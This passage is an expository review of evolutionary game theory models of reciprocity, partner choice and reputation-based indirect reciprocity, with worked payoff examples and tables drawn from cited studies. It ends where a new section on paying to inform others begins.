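In Fletcher and Zwick's second model, helpers cannot share genes with those they help. Members of two species meet at random for four rounds, and each species contains tit-for-tat players and defectors. Help goes only to the other species, as it does between cleaner fish and the larger fish they clean. In one run, as in the example from Fletcher's talk, a helper in species 1 loses 2 to give 1.5, and a helper in species 2 loses 0.1 to give 5.

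The conditions follow from the same count of help. Tit-for-tat players in species 1 receive 3p more acts than defectors and give 1 + 3p more, where p is now the share of tit-for-tat players in species 2. They increase if

3p × 5 > (1 + 3p) × 2,

which requires p to exceed 2/9. In species 2, helping is so cheap that tit-for-tat increases as soon as about 2.4 per cent of species 1 play it.

The run starts with tit-for-tat at 20 per cent in species 1 and 10 per cent in species 2. Because 10 per cent is below the threshold of 2/9, tit-for-tat at first declines in species 1. Meanwhile it increases in species 2, and once it passes the threshold there, it rises in both species until no defectors are left. The margin is narrow, as tit-for-tat falls to about 3 per cent in species 1 before it recovers.

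In another run, the helpers in species 1 help unconditionally and start at only 1 per cent of their species. They still take over, because half of species 2 plays tit-for-tat and returns their help. Carriers of a strategy can thus receive extra help because their partners respond to them, even if their own behaviour is unconditional.

Fletcher and Zwick conclude that kinship and reciprocity rely on the "same underlying mechanism". Their results better support their more modest claim that these are alternative ways of meeting one requirement. The two-species model is easy to describe as trade, in which a member of species 1 gives up 2 and a tit-for-tat partner gives it 5 in the next round. That description explains why helping benefits the helper, without comparing carriers and non-carriers.

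### Incentives without variation

The comparison becomes impossible when everyone plays tit-for-tat. There are no non-carriers, so the strategy doesn't covary with anything, and Queller's ratio is zero divided by zero. A player in this population still has a reason to help. Suppose it withholds help once, then helps in every later round regardless of what its partner does. It saves c that round, but with probability w there is another round, in which its partner withholds b in return. On average, the player loses more than it saves if wb > c.

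This is Nowak's rule again, derived from one pair without reference to the rest of the population. It also explains why r approaches w as tit-for-tat becomes common. When all partners reciprocate, w is the probability that helping brings help in return. A rare defector makes the difference measurable, because it doesn't receive the help that helping would have brought.

A defender of the assortment account can reply that selection has nothing to act on in a uniform population, and that as soon as a defector appears, it receives less help than the others, which is the required assortment. This is true, and it follows from the arithmetic of costly help. But the defector receives less because its partners respond to its behaviour, and tit-for-tat is just as good a reply to itself even if no defector ever appears.

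Rational players provide a clearer test, because they can cooperate without any selection. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. As *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes, the folk theorem guarantees that mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if the game has enough rounds. The players must not know which round is the last, or they would have no reason to help in it. Two neighbours who expect to keep meeting can therefore exchange favours for years, even if neither has any offspring and no strategy becomes more common. The condition that carriers receive more help than non-carriers does not cover this case.

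The incentive view is weaker at predicting which equilibrium a population will reach. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many outcomes between it and mutual cooperation. In a population of tit-for-tat players and defectors, the formula for r gives the share of reciprocators at which selection begins to favour helping, which the incentive alone does not.

### Why anyone should react to a defection

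Incentives keep tit-for-tat players cooperating only if their partners retaliate against defection, and it isn't obvious why selection should preserve retaliation. André (2010), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, points out that a partner who defected once may intend to cooperate from then on, in which case retaliating ruins a good relationship. In a population of cooperators, only rare mutants defect, so selection on how players respond to defection depends entirely on those mutants.

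The ten-round game with b = 4 and c = 1 illustrates the problem. Some mutants always defect. Others open with a defection and then copy their partner. Against these mutants, tit-for-tat players and unconditional helpers earn:

| | Partner defects once, then copies | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 15 | −1 |
| **Always-help** | 26 | −10 |

If more than 45% of the rare defecting partners are the kind that defects only once, always-help earns more than tit-for-tat against defectors and the same against everyone else, so it spreads. Once it is common, a player who opens with a defection earns 31 from an unconditional helper, while unconditional helpers earn 30 from one another. Opening with a defection then spreads too, and the original cooperation breaks down. Similarly, cooperation in Nowak's simulations typically ended after reciprocators had drifted towards excessive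 leniency.

André argues that most models avoid this difficulty by restricting the available strategies. If players can react only to the last round, for example, those who have defected tend to be defectors by nature, so their past behaviour is a good guide to what they will do next. He calls this the social types explanation. It makes sense of reciprocity, but only because the modeller has ruled out players whose behaviour changes in more complicated ways. André finds this implausible for humans, whose brains evolved to adjust behaviour to circumstances.

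A less common assumption is that defections are mostly mistakes by ordinary players. Retaliation then makes sense only if players also react to their own mistakes, as win-stay, lose-shift players do. André doubts that three defections in a row by the same partner are likely to be accidents.

He proposes instead, based on a model by the biologist Olof Leimar, that past behaviour reveals a partner's current incentives. Each player is in one of two situations with respect to each partner. In the good situation, the benefit of receiving help exceeds the cost of giving it (b₁ > c₁). In the bad situation, it does not (b₂ ≤ c₂). Only the player knows its own situation, which can change during the encounter but usually lasts for a while. Players copy their partner's last move when in the good situation and defect when in the bad one.

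In André's example, two such players exchange help until one of them enters the bad situation and stops. The partner would still benefit from continued exchange, but it also stops, because the defection shows that help is unlikely to be returned. When the first player's situation improves, it helps again and cooperation resumes. Defections now occur regularly in a population where everyone has the same strategy, so selection constantly favours the right response to them. Helping is also an honest signal. A player in the bad situation could pretend to be in the good one only by helping, and it would lose more by doing so than it would gain from the returned help. A promise to help would not reveal a player's situation, because a player in either situation could make one without losing anything.

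André shows that rare mutants can't destabilise this strategy if two further conditions hold. Situations must change rarely enough within an encounter, and c₁c₂ must be at least as large as b₁b₂. The second condition means that when one player is in the good situation and the other in the bad one, no rate of exchange would leave both better off. If b₁ = 4 and c₁ = 1, help in the bad situation must cost at least four times what it is worth to receive. This requirement is demanding, but André presents it as sufficient, not necessary. He also shows that a combination of this strategy and a more cautious version of it can invade defectors, but leaves open how often this would happen.

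The two explanations of reciprocity fit the two sides of the main dispute. In the assortment explanation, social types differ in strategy, so Queller's covariance applies. In André's model, everyone can have the same strategy, and the help a player receives varies as its circumstances, and therefore its own behaviour, change. Giving help is then strongly correlated with receiving it, but not with any gene. André considers the choice between the explanations largely empirical. He thinks the incentive explanation fits human behaviour better, since people often reciprocate before they know each other's character and change how they treat partners they have known for a long time.

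### Responsiveness, relatedness and synergy

Many animals reciprocate with relatives, so a general theory has to combine the two sources of help. Van Cleve and Akçay (2014), in *Pathways to social evolution*, model individuals that inherit a preference for either helping or defecting. In each round of a very long game, an individual copies its partner's last move with probability ρ, here called its responsiveness, and otherwise follows its preference. With probability r, its partner is of its own type because of relatedness or some other sorting, and otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. A preference for helping spreads if

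b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

| Relatedness r | Responsiveness ρ | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 0 | 2 |
| **0** | 1/2 | 2 |
| **1/2** | 1/2 | 1.25 |

The last threshold is above 1, the value it would have if relatedness and responsiveness simply added up. It is higher because a responsive individual with a helpful relative gives more help in return, which reduces its own payoff. In larger groups the combination can instead make cooperation easier, since a relative's help may prompt other members to help too. If r and ρ are both 0.1 in a group of five, and b is the benefit to each of the other members, Van Cleve and Akçay's formula gives a threshold of 1.13, compared with 1.25 without the interaction between relatedness and responsiveness.

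Van Cleve and Akçay conclude that relatedness and responsiveness are distinct causes that no single index of assortment can replace. They criticise Fletcher and Doebeli in particular. Comparing only how much help each type receives gives a threshold of (1 + ρ)/(r + ρ), which is 1.5 instead of 1.25 in the last row of the table.

But this calculation assumes that helpers always give one more act per round than defectors. When individuals respond to their partners, helpers sometimes withhold help and defectors sometimes give it. In the example, helpers receive 0.67 more acts per round than defectors and give 0.83 more. Queller's rule divides the first figure by the second, which gives an assortment coefficient of 0.8 and the correct threshold of 1.25. The same division recovers Van Cleve and Akçay's formula for every value of r and ρ. Their criticism therefore applies to the simpler inequality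 that Fletcher and Doebeli derived for fixed behaviour, but not to Queller's ratio.

Their causal point still holds after this correction. A coefficient of 0.8 could come from relatedness alone, from responsiveness alone or from both, and the same intervention would affect each case differently. Either shuffling partners or preventing them from responding would raise the threshold in the last row of the table from 1.25 to 2. If the entire coefficient came from responsiveness, shuffling partners would not change the threshold.

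Whether reciprocity needs a cluster to get started depends on how defectors behave. In this model they respond too, so a lone helper with random partners gets some help in return. With b = 4, c = 1 and ρ = 1/2, it earns about 0.67 per round among defectors who earn nothing from one another, and helping can spread from a single mutant. If the defectors never respond, Van Cleve and Akçay's general condition takes the same form as the one for tit-for-tat, with the helpers' responsiveness in place of w. The need for a cluster therefore comes from unconditional defectors, not from repetition or random pairing as such.

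Synergy has a separate effect. Suppose partners are random, with b = 4, c = 1 and ρ = 0.2, so that responsiveness alone is too weak to support helping. If each player also gets a bonus in every round in which both help, a bonus above about 0.19 lets helping persist once it is common, and a bonus above 1.2 lets it spread even when it is rare. Responsiveness and synergy can therefore compensate for each other, but unlike responsiveness, synergy makes the advantage of helping depend on how many others help.

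### Passing help on to strangers

Conditional behaviour doesn't always provide an incentive to cooperate. In generalized reciprocity, an individual helps its next partner if its last partner helped it, whoever the two partners are. It doesn't need to recognize individuals, and it needs to remember only the last round. *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity* (Rankin and Taborsky, 2009) cites experiments that found this behaviour in Norway rats, and psychologists have repeatedly observed it in humans.

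Rankin and Taborsky model a population so large that no two individuals ever meet twice. They show that, with random partners, no payoffs make generalized reciprocity stable against both unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors. Help may be passed on many times, but it never returns to the player who gave it. Defectors therefore receive as much help as reciprocators do, so help is not assorted and players have no incentive to give it.

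When a fraction v of encounters take place between players of the same strategy, generalized reciprocity resists defectors in the donation game only if vb > c. This is Hamilton's rule with v in place of r, so responding to past treatment gives no advantage over unconditional helping. With b = 4 and c = 1, more than a quarter of encounters must be with one's own type, compared with one in thirty-one for a cluster of tit-for-tat players. Generalized reciprocity resists unconditional helpers only if vb < c, so it can never resist both them and defectors.

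Diminishing returns from joint help make stability possible, but only within narrow limits. Suppose that b = 2 and c = 1, that each player's payoff falls by 0.25 when both help, and that reciprocators help in half of their first encounters. Under Rankin and Taborsky's conditions, v must then lie between about 0.56 and 0.64. Defectors invade if v is below this range, and unconditional helpers invade if it is above.

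In small populations, generalized reciprocity can return help to the player who gave it. With only two individuals, it is the same as tit-for-tat. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) shows that in a finite population it can support full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium under the same basic condition as direct reciprocity, which is that the probability that a pair meets again must exceed c/b. But the incentive becomes very weak as the population grows. In a population of 50, with b = 4, c = 1 and a probability of 0.9 that a pair meets again, players who use direct reciprocity can overlook up to 72 per cent of defections before defecting becomes profitable, whereas those who use generalized reciprocity can overlook less than 6 per cent.

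Pal and colleagues then simulated populations in which individuals copied successful strategies and new strategies were rare. When pairs were almost certain to meet again, direct reciprocity led mostly to cooperation. Generalized reciprocity still ended in defection across a range of population sizes, selection strengths and benefit-to-cost ratios, even though a cooperative equilibrium existed.

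## Choosing and leaving partners

A tit-for-tat player that meets a defector stops helping but stays with it. It could instead leave and look for another partner. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, compare much cooperation to trade, in which an organism may turn down one partner because another offers a better deal. Choosing partners is the most direct way for unrelated cooperators to end up together.

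### How leaving sorts partners

Suppose that 800 cooperators and 800 defectors play the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Cooperators help whoever they are with. Everyone, including defectors, leaves a partner that has defected, and chance separates a fifth of the other pairs after each round. Nobody knows anything about a new partner. On average, the first cycle goes as follows:

1. Everyone meets a partner at random. This produces 200 pairs of cooperators, 400 mixed pairs and 200 pairs of defectors.
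2. They play one round. Half of each type's partners cooperate, so cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2.
3. All 600 pairs that contain a defector break up. Chance separates 40 of the 200 pairs of cooperators, and the other 160 stay together.
4. The pool of singles now contains 480 cooperators and all 800 defectors. They pair up at random, which produces 90 new pairs of cooperators.

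There are now 250 pairs of cooperators, compared with the 200 that chance alone would give. The sorting continues in later rounds:

| Round | Cooperators' partners that cooperate | Defectors' partners that cooperate | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | 62.5% | 37.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **3** | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| **Eventually** | 69.1% | 30.9% | 1.76 | 1.24 |

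This is assortment of partners, and it works even if no one can spot a cooperator in advance. Cooperators stay with other cooperators they happen to meet, while defectors start every round with someone new from a pool that is mostly defectors. If defectors also stayed with one another, the pool would remain half cooperators, but sorting would be even stronger because many defectors would be outside the pool. Eventually, 83 per cent of cooperators' partners would cooperate, compared with 17 per cent of defectors' partners.

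The amount of sorting depends on how mixed the population is. In the original version, where everyone leaves defectors, it eventually reaches these levels:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' partners that cooperate | Defectors' partners that cooperate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| **10%** | 30% | 8% | 0.22 |
| **50%** | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| **90%** | 92% | 70% | 0.22 |
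| **99%** | 99.0% | 95.4% | 0.04 |

Under Skyrms's condition, cooperators do better than defectors only if the difference is more than a quarter, which here requires cooperators to make up between about 13 and 87 per cent of the population. When they are rarer than that, they seldom find one another, and when they are more common, a defector that loses its partner will almost certainly find another cooperator to exploit. If selection is slow enough for the pairs to settle, a population that starts within the range ends up as a mixture with about 87 per cent cooperators.

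### Leaving as punishment

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can also leave their partners. Earlier theorists had shown that, with this option, no equilibrium has everyone helping from the first round of each partnership. A mutant could defect, leave at once and do the same to its next partner, earning b in every round while the others earned at most b − c.

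Players can prevent this by withholding help at the start of every partnership. Researchers call these opening rounds a trust-building phase, although trust comes from both players staying through them. One round may be enough or several may be necessary, depending on the benefit and how long partnerships last.

Graser and colleagues compare two strategies, which we will call retaliators and leavers. Both withhold help in the first round and help from the second round on. If the partner defects after the first round, a retaliator defects until chance separates the pair, whereas a leaver ends the partnership.

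In their example, b is 3, c is 1 and a pair has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each round unless someone leaves. Retaliators and leavers each earn 1.6 per round among their own kind, because they spend 80 per cent of their rounds helping each other. A lone player that always defects and never leaves earns 0.48 per round among retaliators, because each partner helps it once and then stops until chance separates them. Among leavers it earns 1.33, because each partner leaves after being exploited and the defector can then find another. Retaliation therefore reduces this defector's earnings more than leaving does. But a defector that left after exploiting each retaliator would also earn 1.33, so the option to leave weakens retaliation.

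Leaving still keeps a rare defector from spreading, because the defector earns 1.33 and the leavers earn 1.6. Leaving punishes the defector, which loses a profitable relationship and has to go through another round without help before it can exploit anyone else. The lone defector and the leavers all have leavers as partners, so partners are not assorted, but help is, because the leavers receive it in 80 per cent of rounds and the defector in 44 per cent.

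Leaving therefore sorts partners when both types are common, and it punishes defection even when almost everyone is the same type. In the population of 800 cooperators and 800 defectors, sorting gave cooperators their advantage, but it could not protect them once defectors became rare. The leavers' opening round protects them in that case because it ensures that every change of partner lowers a player's payoff.

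### Simulations with and without the option to leave

Graser and colleagues then let strategies evolve in a population of 100. Each strategy was a small machine with several internal states. The current state determined whether the player helped, defected or left, and the partner's last action determined the next state. In selection events, the offspring of successful strategies replaced existing players. Mutations occurred once per 250 selection events on average and could produce machines of any complexity. In a second set of simulations, players could only help or defect, so they played an ordinary repeated game.

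Graser and colleagues varied the benefit from one to six times the cost, and the probability that chance left a pair together from 0.01 to 0.95. At every combination, cooperation was at least as common with the option to leave as without it. Averaged over all combinations, it was 42 per cent higher in relative terms, though they point out that the exact size of the increase depends on the range of benefits. Even with the option to leave, average cooperation reached at most about 79 per cent at any combination, because populations kept moving between cooperation and defection.

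As in Nowak's simulations, cooperation usually broke down after players had become too lenient. The lenient players here are mutants that have lost the ability to leave a partner. These mutants can become common by chance while everyone cooperates after the first round, and defectors can then invade.

Whether assortment makes it harder for defectors to take over depends on the mutation rate. If mutations are so rare that tolerant players either die out or take over before the next mutant appears, defectors meet only tolerant players. Nobody leaves a partner, so partners are not assorted, and populations of leavers are no more secure than populations of retaliators. If mutations are more frequent, defectors can appear while leavers and tolerant players are both present. The leavers abandon defectors and stay with cooperative partners, while tolerant players keep helping defectors. Defectors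 then need more tolerant players before they can take over, and if they fail, they leave fewer tolerant players behind.

Graser and colleagues checked this explanation by calculating how often a population of 40 would contain each of four strategies: leavers, retaliators, tolerant players and defectors. As the mutation rate rose, the population spent more time with leavers relative to retaliators. The trend reversed only when mutation was so frequent that selection had little effect.

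Cooperation also increased partly because populations escaped from universal defection sooner when players could leave. Suppose that defectors that leave after every round replace ordinary defectors by chance, which does not change anyone's payoff. A few of the leavers described above can then invade safely, because their defecting partners go away before receiving any help, and any partner that stays must be another leaver. This route does not require a minimum length of partnership.

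These simulations suggest that Lehmann and Keller went too far in arguing that the option to leave cannot by itself promote cooperation in a population that has none. Leaving can reveal who is willing to cooperate before anyone has taken a risk. But the leavers gain only by meeting each other repeatedly and responding to what they observe, so the result is compatible with Lehmann and Keller's broader claim that one of their four conditions must hold.

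### Choosiness and cooperation

In these models, a player either helps or doesn't. McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, simulated individuals that vary in how much they help. Each individual inherits both the effort it puts into benefiting its partner and the least effort it will accept from a partner. Neither trait changes during its life, so it can't respond to a lazy partner by reducing its own effort. It can only leave, and finding a replacement lowers its payoff.

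The University of Bristol's research summary, *Why it pays to be choosy*, gives two conditions for leaving to be worthwhile. Better partners must exist, and there must be enough time left to benefit from one. In the population of 800 cooperators and 800 defectors, once the sorting has settled, a cooperator that leaves a defector has a 31 per cent chance of finding a cooperator, who is worth 4 more per round for an average of five rounds. Changing partner once is therefore worth 0.31 × 4 × 5, or about 6.2, and a cooperator should stay if searching would reduce its payoff by more than that. The limit would be 1.2 if partnerships lasted only one round, and 0.2 if they lasted five rounds but only 1 per cent of the pool cooperated.

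Once some individuals are choosy, uncooperative ones keep losing their partners and having to search for new ones, which lowers their fitness. Cooperativeness therefore increases, which makes it worthwhile to demand still more from a partner. In the simulations, choosiness and cooperativeness rose together even when the population started out uncooperative. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting competition to be more generous than others "competitive altruism".

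How far the process goes depends critically on how much variation is maintained by mutation and similar processes. If all potential partners are equally cooperative, a choosy individual spends time and effort searching and gains nothing. McNamara and Leimar (2010), in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, argue that variation generally promotes choosiness, which in turn penalises the uncooperative. But partner choice also tends to remove the uncooperative individuals that make it useful, so something has to keep producing them. In the simulations of leavers and retaliators, too, assortment helped only when mutation kept several strategies in the population at once.

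Search costs can increase the cooperators' advantage because defectors search more often. In the settled population of cooperators and defectors, every defector has to search after every round, but only 45 per cent of cooperators do. A cost of 0.5 per search would raise the cooperators' lead from 0.53 to 0.80 per round, as long as cooperators kept leaving defectors. Search costs stop the sorting only when they are high enough to make cooperators stay with defectors.

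A shortage of partners can stop it even if searching carries no penalty. If a cooperator and a defector separate when nobody else is looking for a partner, they can only pair with each other again. Available partners also tend to be less cooperative than the population as a whole, as a review published by Peer Community In notes. Once the population settles, half of all individuals cooperate, but fewer than a third of those looking for a partner do. A player that judged its prospects by the population average would therefore leave too readily.

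### Whether partner choice is a separate mechanism

Lehmann and Keller deliberately left partner choice off their list of four conditions. They accept that it can be a powerful way of bringing cooperators together, but argue that it requires information about how cooperative a partner is. They think this information usually comes from repeated interaction in nature, and repeated interaction is already on the list. They would add partner choice to their model as a parameter that makes cooperative individuals less likely to interact with those that have not cooperated before.

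Partner choice needs information. If players left at random, good partnerships would break up as often as bad ones, and leaving would not separate cooperators from defectors. But players can manage with very little information. In Graser and colleagues' model, they know only how their current partner has treated them, so a defector can start afresh with each new partner. Players can also learn about a partner from its reputation before the first round, as in the simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, where choosy strategies made up about half the population and cooperation averaged 88 per cent.

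But players can use the same information either to vary their help or to leave a partner, and experiments could distinguish these uses. Suppose an experimenter forced all partners to stay together for ten rounds. Tit-for-tat players would keep their advantage, as in the ten-round game. The 800 cooperators, who help any partner they have, would lose theirs because half of them would be stuck with defectors. If the experimenter instead let players leave but prevented them from varying their help, only the 800 cooperators would keep their advantage.

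Lehmann and Keller's classification can still reasonably group leaving with retaliation, because in both cases helping brings the helper more help later. But the distinction matters for explaining why cooperation spreads, because retaliation changes how partners treat each other, whereas leaving can also change who the partners are.

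## Reputation and the cost of observing others

A defector that loses its partner can start afresh with a new one only if the new partner doesn't know its reputation. Under indirect reciprocity, the new partner knows it with probability q, and cooperation requires that q exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperation, c/b. Nowak and Sigmund published this condition in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998).

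### From one act to the next donor's decision

An act of help has to go through four steps before it benefits the helper:

1. A donor meets a recipient and either helps or refuses.
2. Other people see what the donor did, or hear about it.
3. They judge the donor by a norm, which is a rule about which acts are good and which are bad, and they remember the verdict or pass it on.
4. The donor later needs help from someone else, who decides on the basis of the donor's reputation.

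Every player therefore decides how to act towards a partner and how to assess what others do. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) treats these two kinds of decision as the core of indirect reciprocity.

In Nowak's model, cooperators help everyone except known defectors. We will call them discriminators and let p be their share of the population. A discriminator receives p acts of help per encounter on average, because other discriminators always help it. A defector receives p(1 − q), so the difference is pq. A discriminator always helps its own kind and helps a defector with probability 1 − q, which averages 1 − q + pq, while defectors give nothing. The assortment coefficient is therefore

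r = pq/(1 − q + pq).

This is the formula for tit-for-tat with q in place of w, so discriminators start to do better than defectors at the same share.

The algebra is the same, but the information comes from different sources. Tit-for-tat players rely on their own memory, so giving everyone a new partner in every round would remove their advantage. Discriminators rely on reputation, so they would keep their advantage with new partners but lose it if nobody could watch other players or talk about them.

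Unlike tit-for-tat players, players who rely on others' experience also have to decide whether someone they see refusing to help is justified.

### Why punishing defectors can ruin a reputation

Under the simplest norm, image scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Suppose that half of a large population discriminates and the other half defects. Everyone starts with a good reputation and knows everyone else's, and a player's latest act determines its reputation. In every round, each player meets a random partner and each decides whether to help the other. With b = 4 and c = 1, discriminators and a rare unconditional cooperator earn:

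| Round | Discriminators with a good reputation | Discriminator earns | Unconditional cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 100% | 1.5 | 1 |
| **3** | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| **4** | 25% | 0.38 | 1 |

In the second round, half of the discriminators meet a defector and refuse to help, which gives them a bad reputation. Other discriminators then refuse to help them and get a bad reputation too, so the amount of help halves in every round. Discriminators still do better than defectors, who receive nothing after the first round. But from the third round on, unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators, so unconditional cooperators can spread, and defectors can then exploit them.

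The problem arises even without defectors. If everyone discriminates but people sometimes fail to help by mistake, some recipients will have bad reputations. Refusing to help one of them saves c but gives the refuser a bad reputation. The next time the refuser needs help, they lose b if the potential helper knows their reputation, which is an average loss of qb. Since cooperation requires qb to be greater than c, a discriminator always does better by helping the people they are supposed to punish.

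Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, start from the puzzle that image scoring had done best in simulations of small isolated groups, although analysis showed that it wasn't in an individual's interest to use it. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

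### Standing and the leading eight

Taking the recipient's reputation into account solves this problem. Under a norm called simple standing, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, players lose their good reputation only if they refuse to help someone with a good reputation. In the example above, discriminators would keep their good reputations and earn 1.5 in every round from the second on, compared with 1 for an unconditional cooperator. Mistakes give discriminators an advantage over unconditional cooperators, because discriminators save c whenever they meet a recipient with a bad reputation, without losing anything.

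*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, which uses such norms to study the judgments of language models, compares simple standing with three others:

| Norm | Helping a good recipient | Refusing a good recipient | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
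| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Norms can also take the donor's previous reputation into account. This makes eight situations to judge, each with two possible verdicts, so there are 256 possible norms. A player's action can also depend on its own reputation and the recipient's, which gives 16 rules of action and 4,096 combinations of norm and rule. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, report that only eight norms keep cooperation high and evolutionarily stable even if players sometimes misreport an act or fail to help. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, but image scoring and shunning are not.

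Under all eight norms, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient remains good. The norms differ only in how they judge three cases: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa describe the keys to success as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving behavior. A player that fails to help by mistake accepts that others will refuse it, and it can regain its good reputation by helping a good recipient.

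Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since characterised all stable norms of this kind, including the leading eight, allowing for several types of error. But they too assume public assessment, so everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to a central authority assigning each reputation and the whole population adopting it.

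### When observers disagree

Without such an authority, a single mistake can spread. Suppose four people, Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora, follow stern judging and start out thinking well of one another. Carl helps somebody, but Anna thinks she saw him refuse, so she considers him bad and refuses to help him when they next meet. Ben and Dora still think Carl is good, so they now consider Anna bad. Ben then refuses to help Anna. Dora approves, but Anna thinks her own refusal was justified, so she now considers Ben bad. Anna's mistake has damaged three reputations, although everyone applied the same norm correctly to what they believed.

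Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this process for each of the leading eight. Players saw 90 per cent of the encounters between others and misperceived 5 per cent of the acts they saw. In a population that also contained unconditional cooperators and defectors, players who followed stern judging ended up with random opinions of everyone. Players who followed a norm called judging ended up thinking everyone was bad.

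Under four of the eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, players considered defectors good between 31 and 50 per cent of the time, because a bad player that refuses to help another bad player becomes good. Defectors can therefore improve their reputations by refusing to help one another, and this becomes easier as the number of defectors grows.

Hilbe and colleagues then let players imitate those with higher payoffs. For each norm, a population of 50 could choose between following it, helping unconditionally and always defecting. With a benefit of five times the cost and the same errors, populations spent the following shares of their time on each strategy:

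| Norm | Followers of the norm | Unconditional cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consistent standing** | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| **Judging** | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| **Staying** | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| **Simple standing** | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| **Stern judging** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Of the three norms without a row, one did slightly better than staying, and the other two did no better than simple standing. Followers of judging never help anyone because they think everyone is bad.

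Consistent standing does best partly because, in every situation, exactly one act gives a donor a good reputation. When two bad players meet, that act is to help, whereas under stern judging it is to refuse. Populations that follow consistent standing always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulate. Hilbe and colleagues found that average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent even when this norm was common. Further simulations suggested that mutants whose strategy differs from consistent standing in a single detail may be able to invade it, so the figure of 89 per cent probably overstates how secure it is.

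The result for stern judging also makes sense in terms of assortment. When opinions are random, discriminators help defectors as often as they help one another. They then receive no more help than defectors do, so r is zero.

The players in these simulations never discuss what they saw, and Hilbe and colleagues suggest that gossip could restore agreement. Another possible remedy is to replace the two verdicts with a numerical score. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, conclude that this can make cooperation stable. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* treats both reputation and help as matters of degree. In that model, missing some encounters mainly affects how quickly opinions settle, not whether cooperation is stable, so it matters much less than the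 threshold q > c/b would suggest.

People may also condemn others less quickly than the players in these models do. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, a 2025 paper that combines an experiment with a model, finds that people revise their opinions of others gradually, and that whether they accept a justified refusal depends on the refuser's standing. If opinions change gradually, one misperceived act should do less damage than it did to Anna, Ben and Carl.

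The kind of error can matter too. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) distinguishes misperceiving an act from recording the wrong verdict on it. An observer who thinks well of everyone can make only the second kind of error. But among followers of the leading eight norms, the two kinds of error have similar effects as long as nearly everyone has a good reputation, because the verdict then depends mainly on the act.

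### Paying to check a partner

In all of these models information is free, but finding out about a partner usually takes time or effort, whether this means asking its former partners or, for a computer program, reading its code. A simple derivation from the donation game, not taken from a published model, shows what difference a price makes. Checkers pay h before each encounter to learn with certainty whether their partner is a defector, and help if it isn't. If a share p of the population are checkers and the rest are defectors, checkers earn p(b − c) − h on average. Defectors earn nothing because every checker recognises them. Checkers therefore do better if

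p > h/(b − c).

With b = 4, c = 1 and h = 0.3, checkers do better only if they make up more than 10 per cent of the population. If checking were free, they would do better at any share.

A harder problem arises once checkers are common. A check saves a player c if its partner is a defector and is wasted otherwise, so it is worth the price only if the share of defectors is greater than h/c, or 30 per cent. When defectors are rarer than that, unconditional cooperators earn more than checkers:

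| Population | Checker | Unconditional cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95% checkers, 5% defectors** | 2.55 | 2.80 | 0 |
| **20% checkers, 75% unconditional, 5% defectors** | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| **5% checkers, 25% unconditional, 70% defectors** | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the first population, a few unconditional cooperators can spread because they avoid the cost of checking. In the second, they have become so common that defectors do best. By the time there are enough defectors to make checking worthwhile again, as in the third population, too few checkers may be left to stop them. All three strategies earn 1.8 if 25 per cent of the population check, 45 per cent help unconditionally and 30 per cent defect, but this balance is unstable. If each strategy grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average, almost any departure from the balance eventually leads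 to a population of defectors. Checkers can spread in that population only if they start as more than 10 per cent of it.

Stern judging makes it harder for unconditional cooperators to invade, because they lose their good reputation whenever they help a defector. If checkers also learned whether a partner's latest act was good under this norm, a few unconditional cooperators among them would do better than the checkers only if defectors made up less than about 6 per cent of the population, instead of 30 per cent. But a population of successful checkers has very few defectors, so unconditional cooperators can still invade. The same problem arises with choosiness about partners.

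### Paying to inform others

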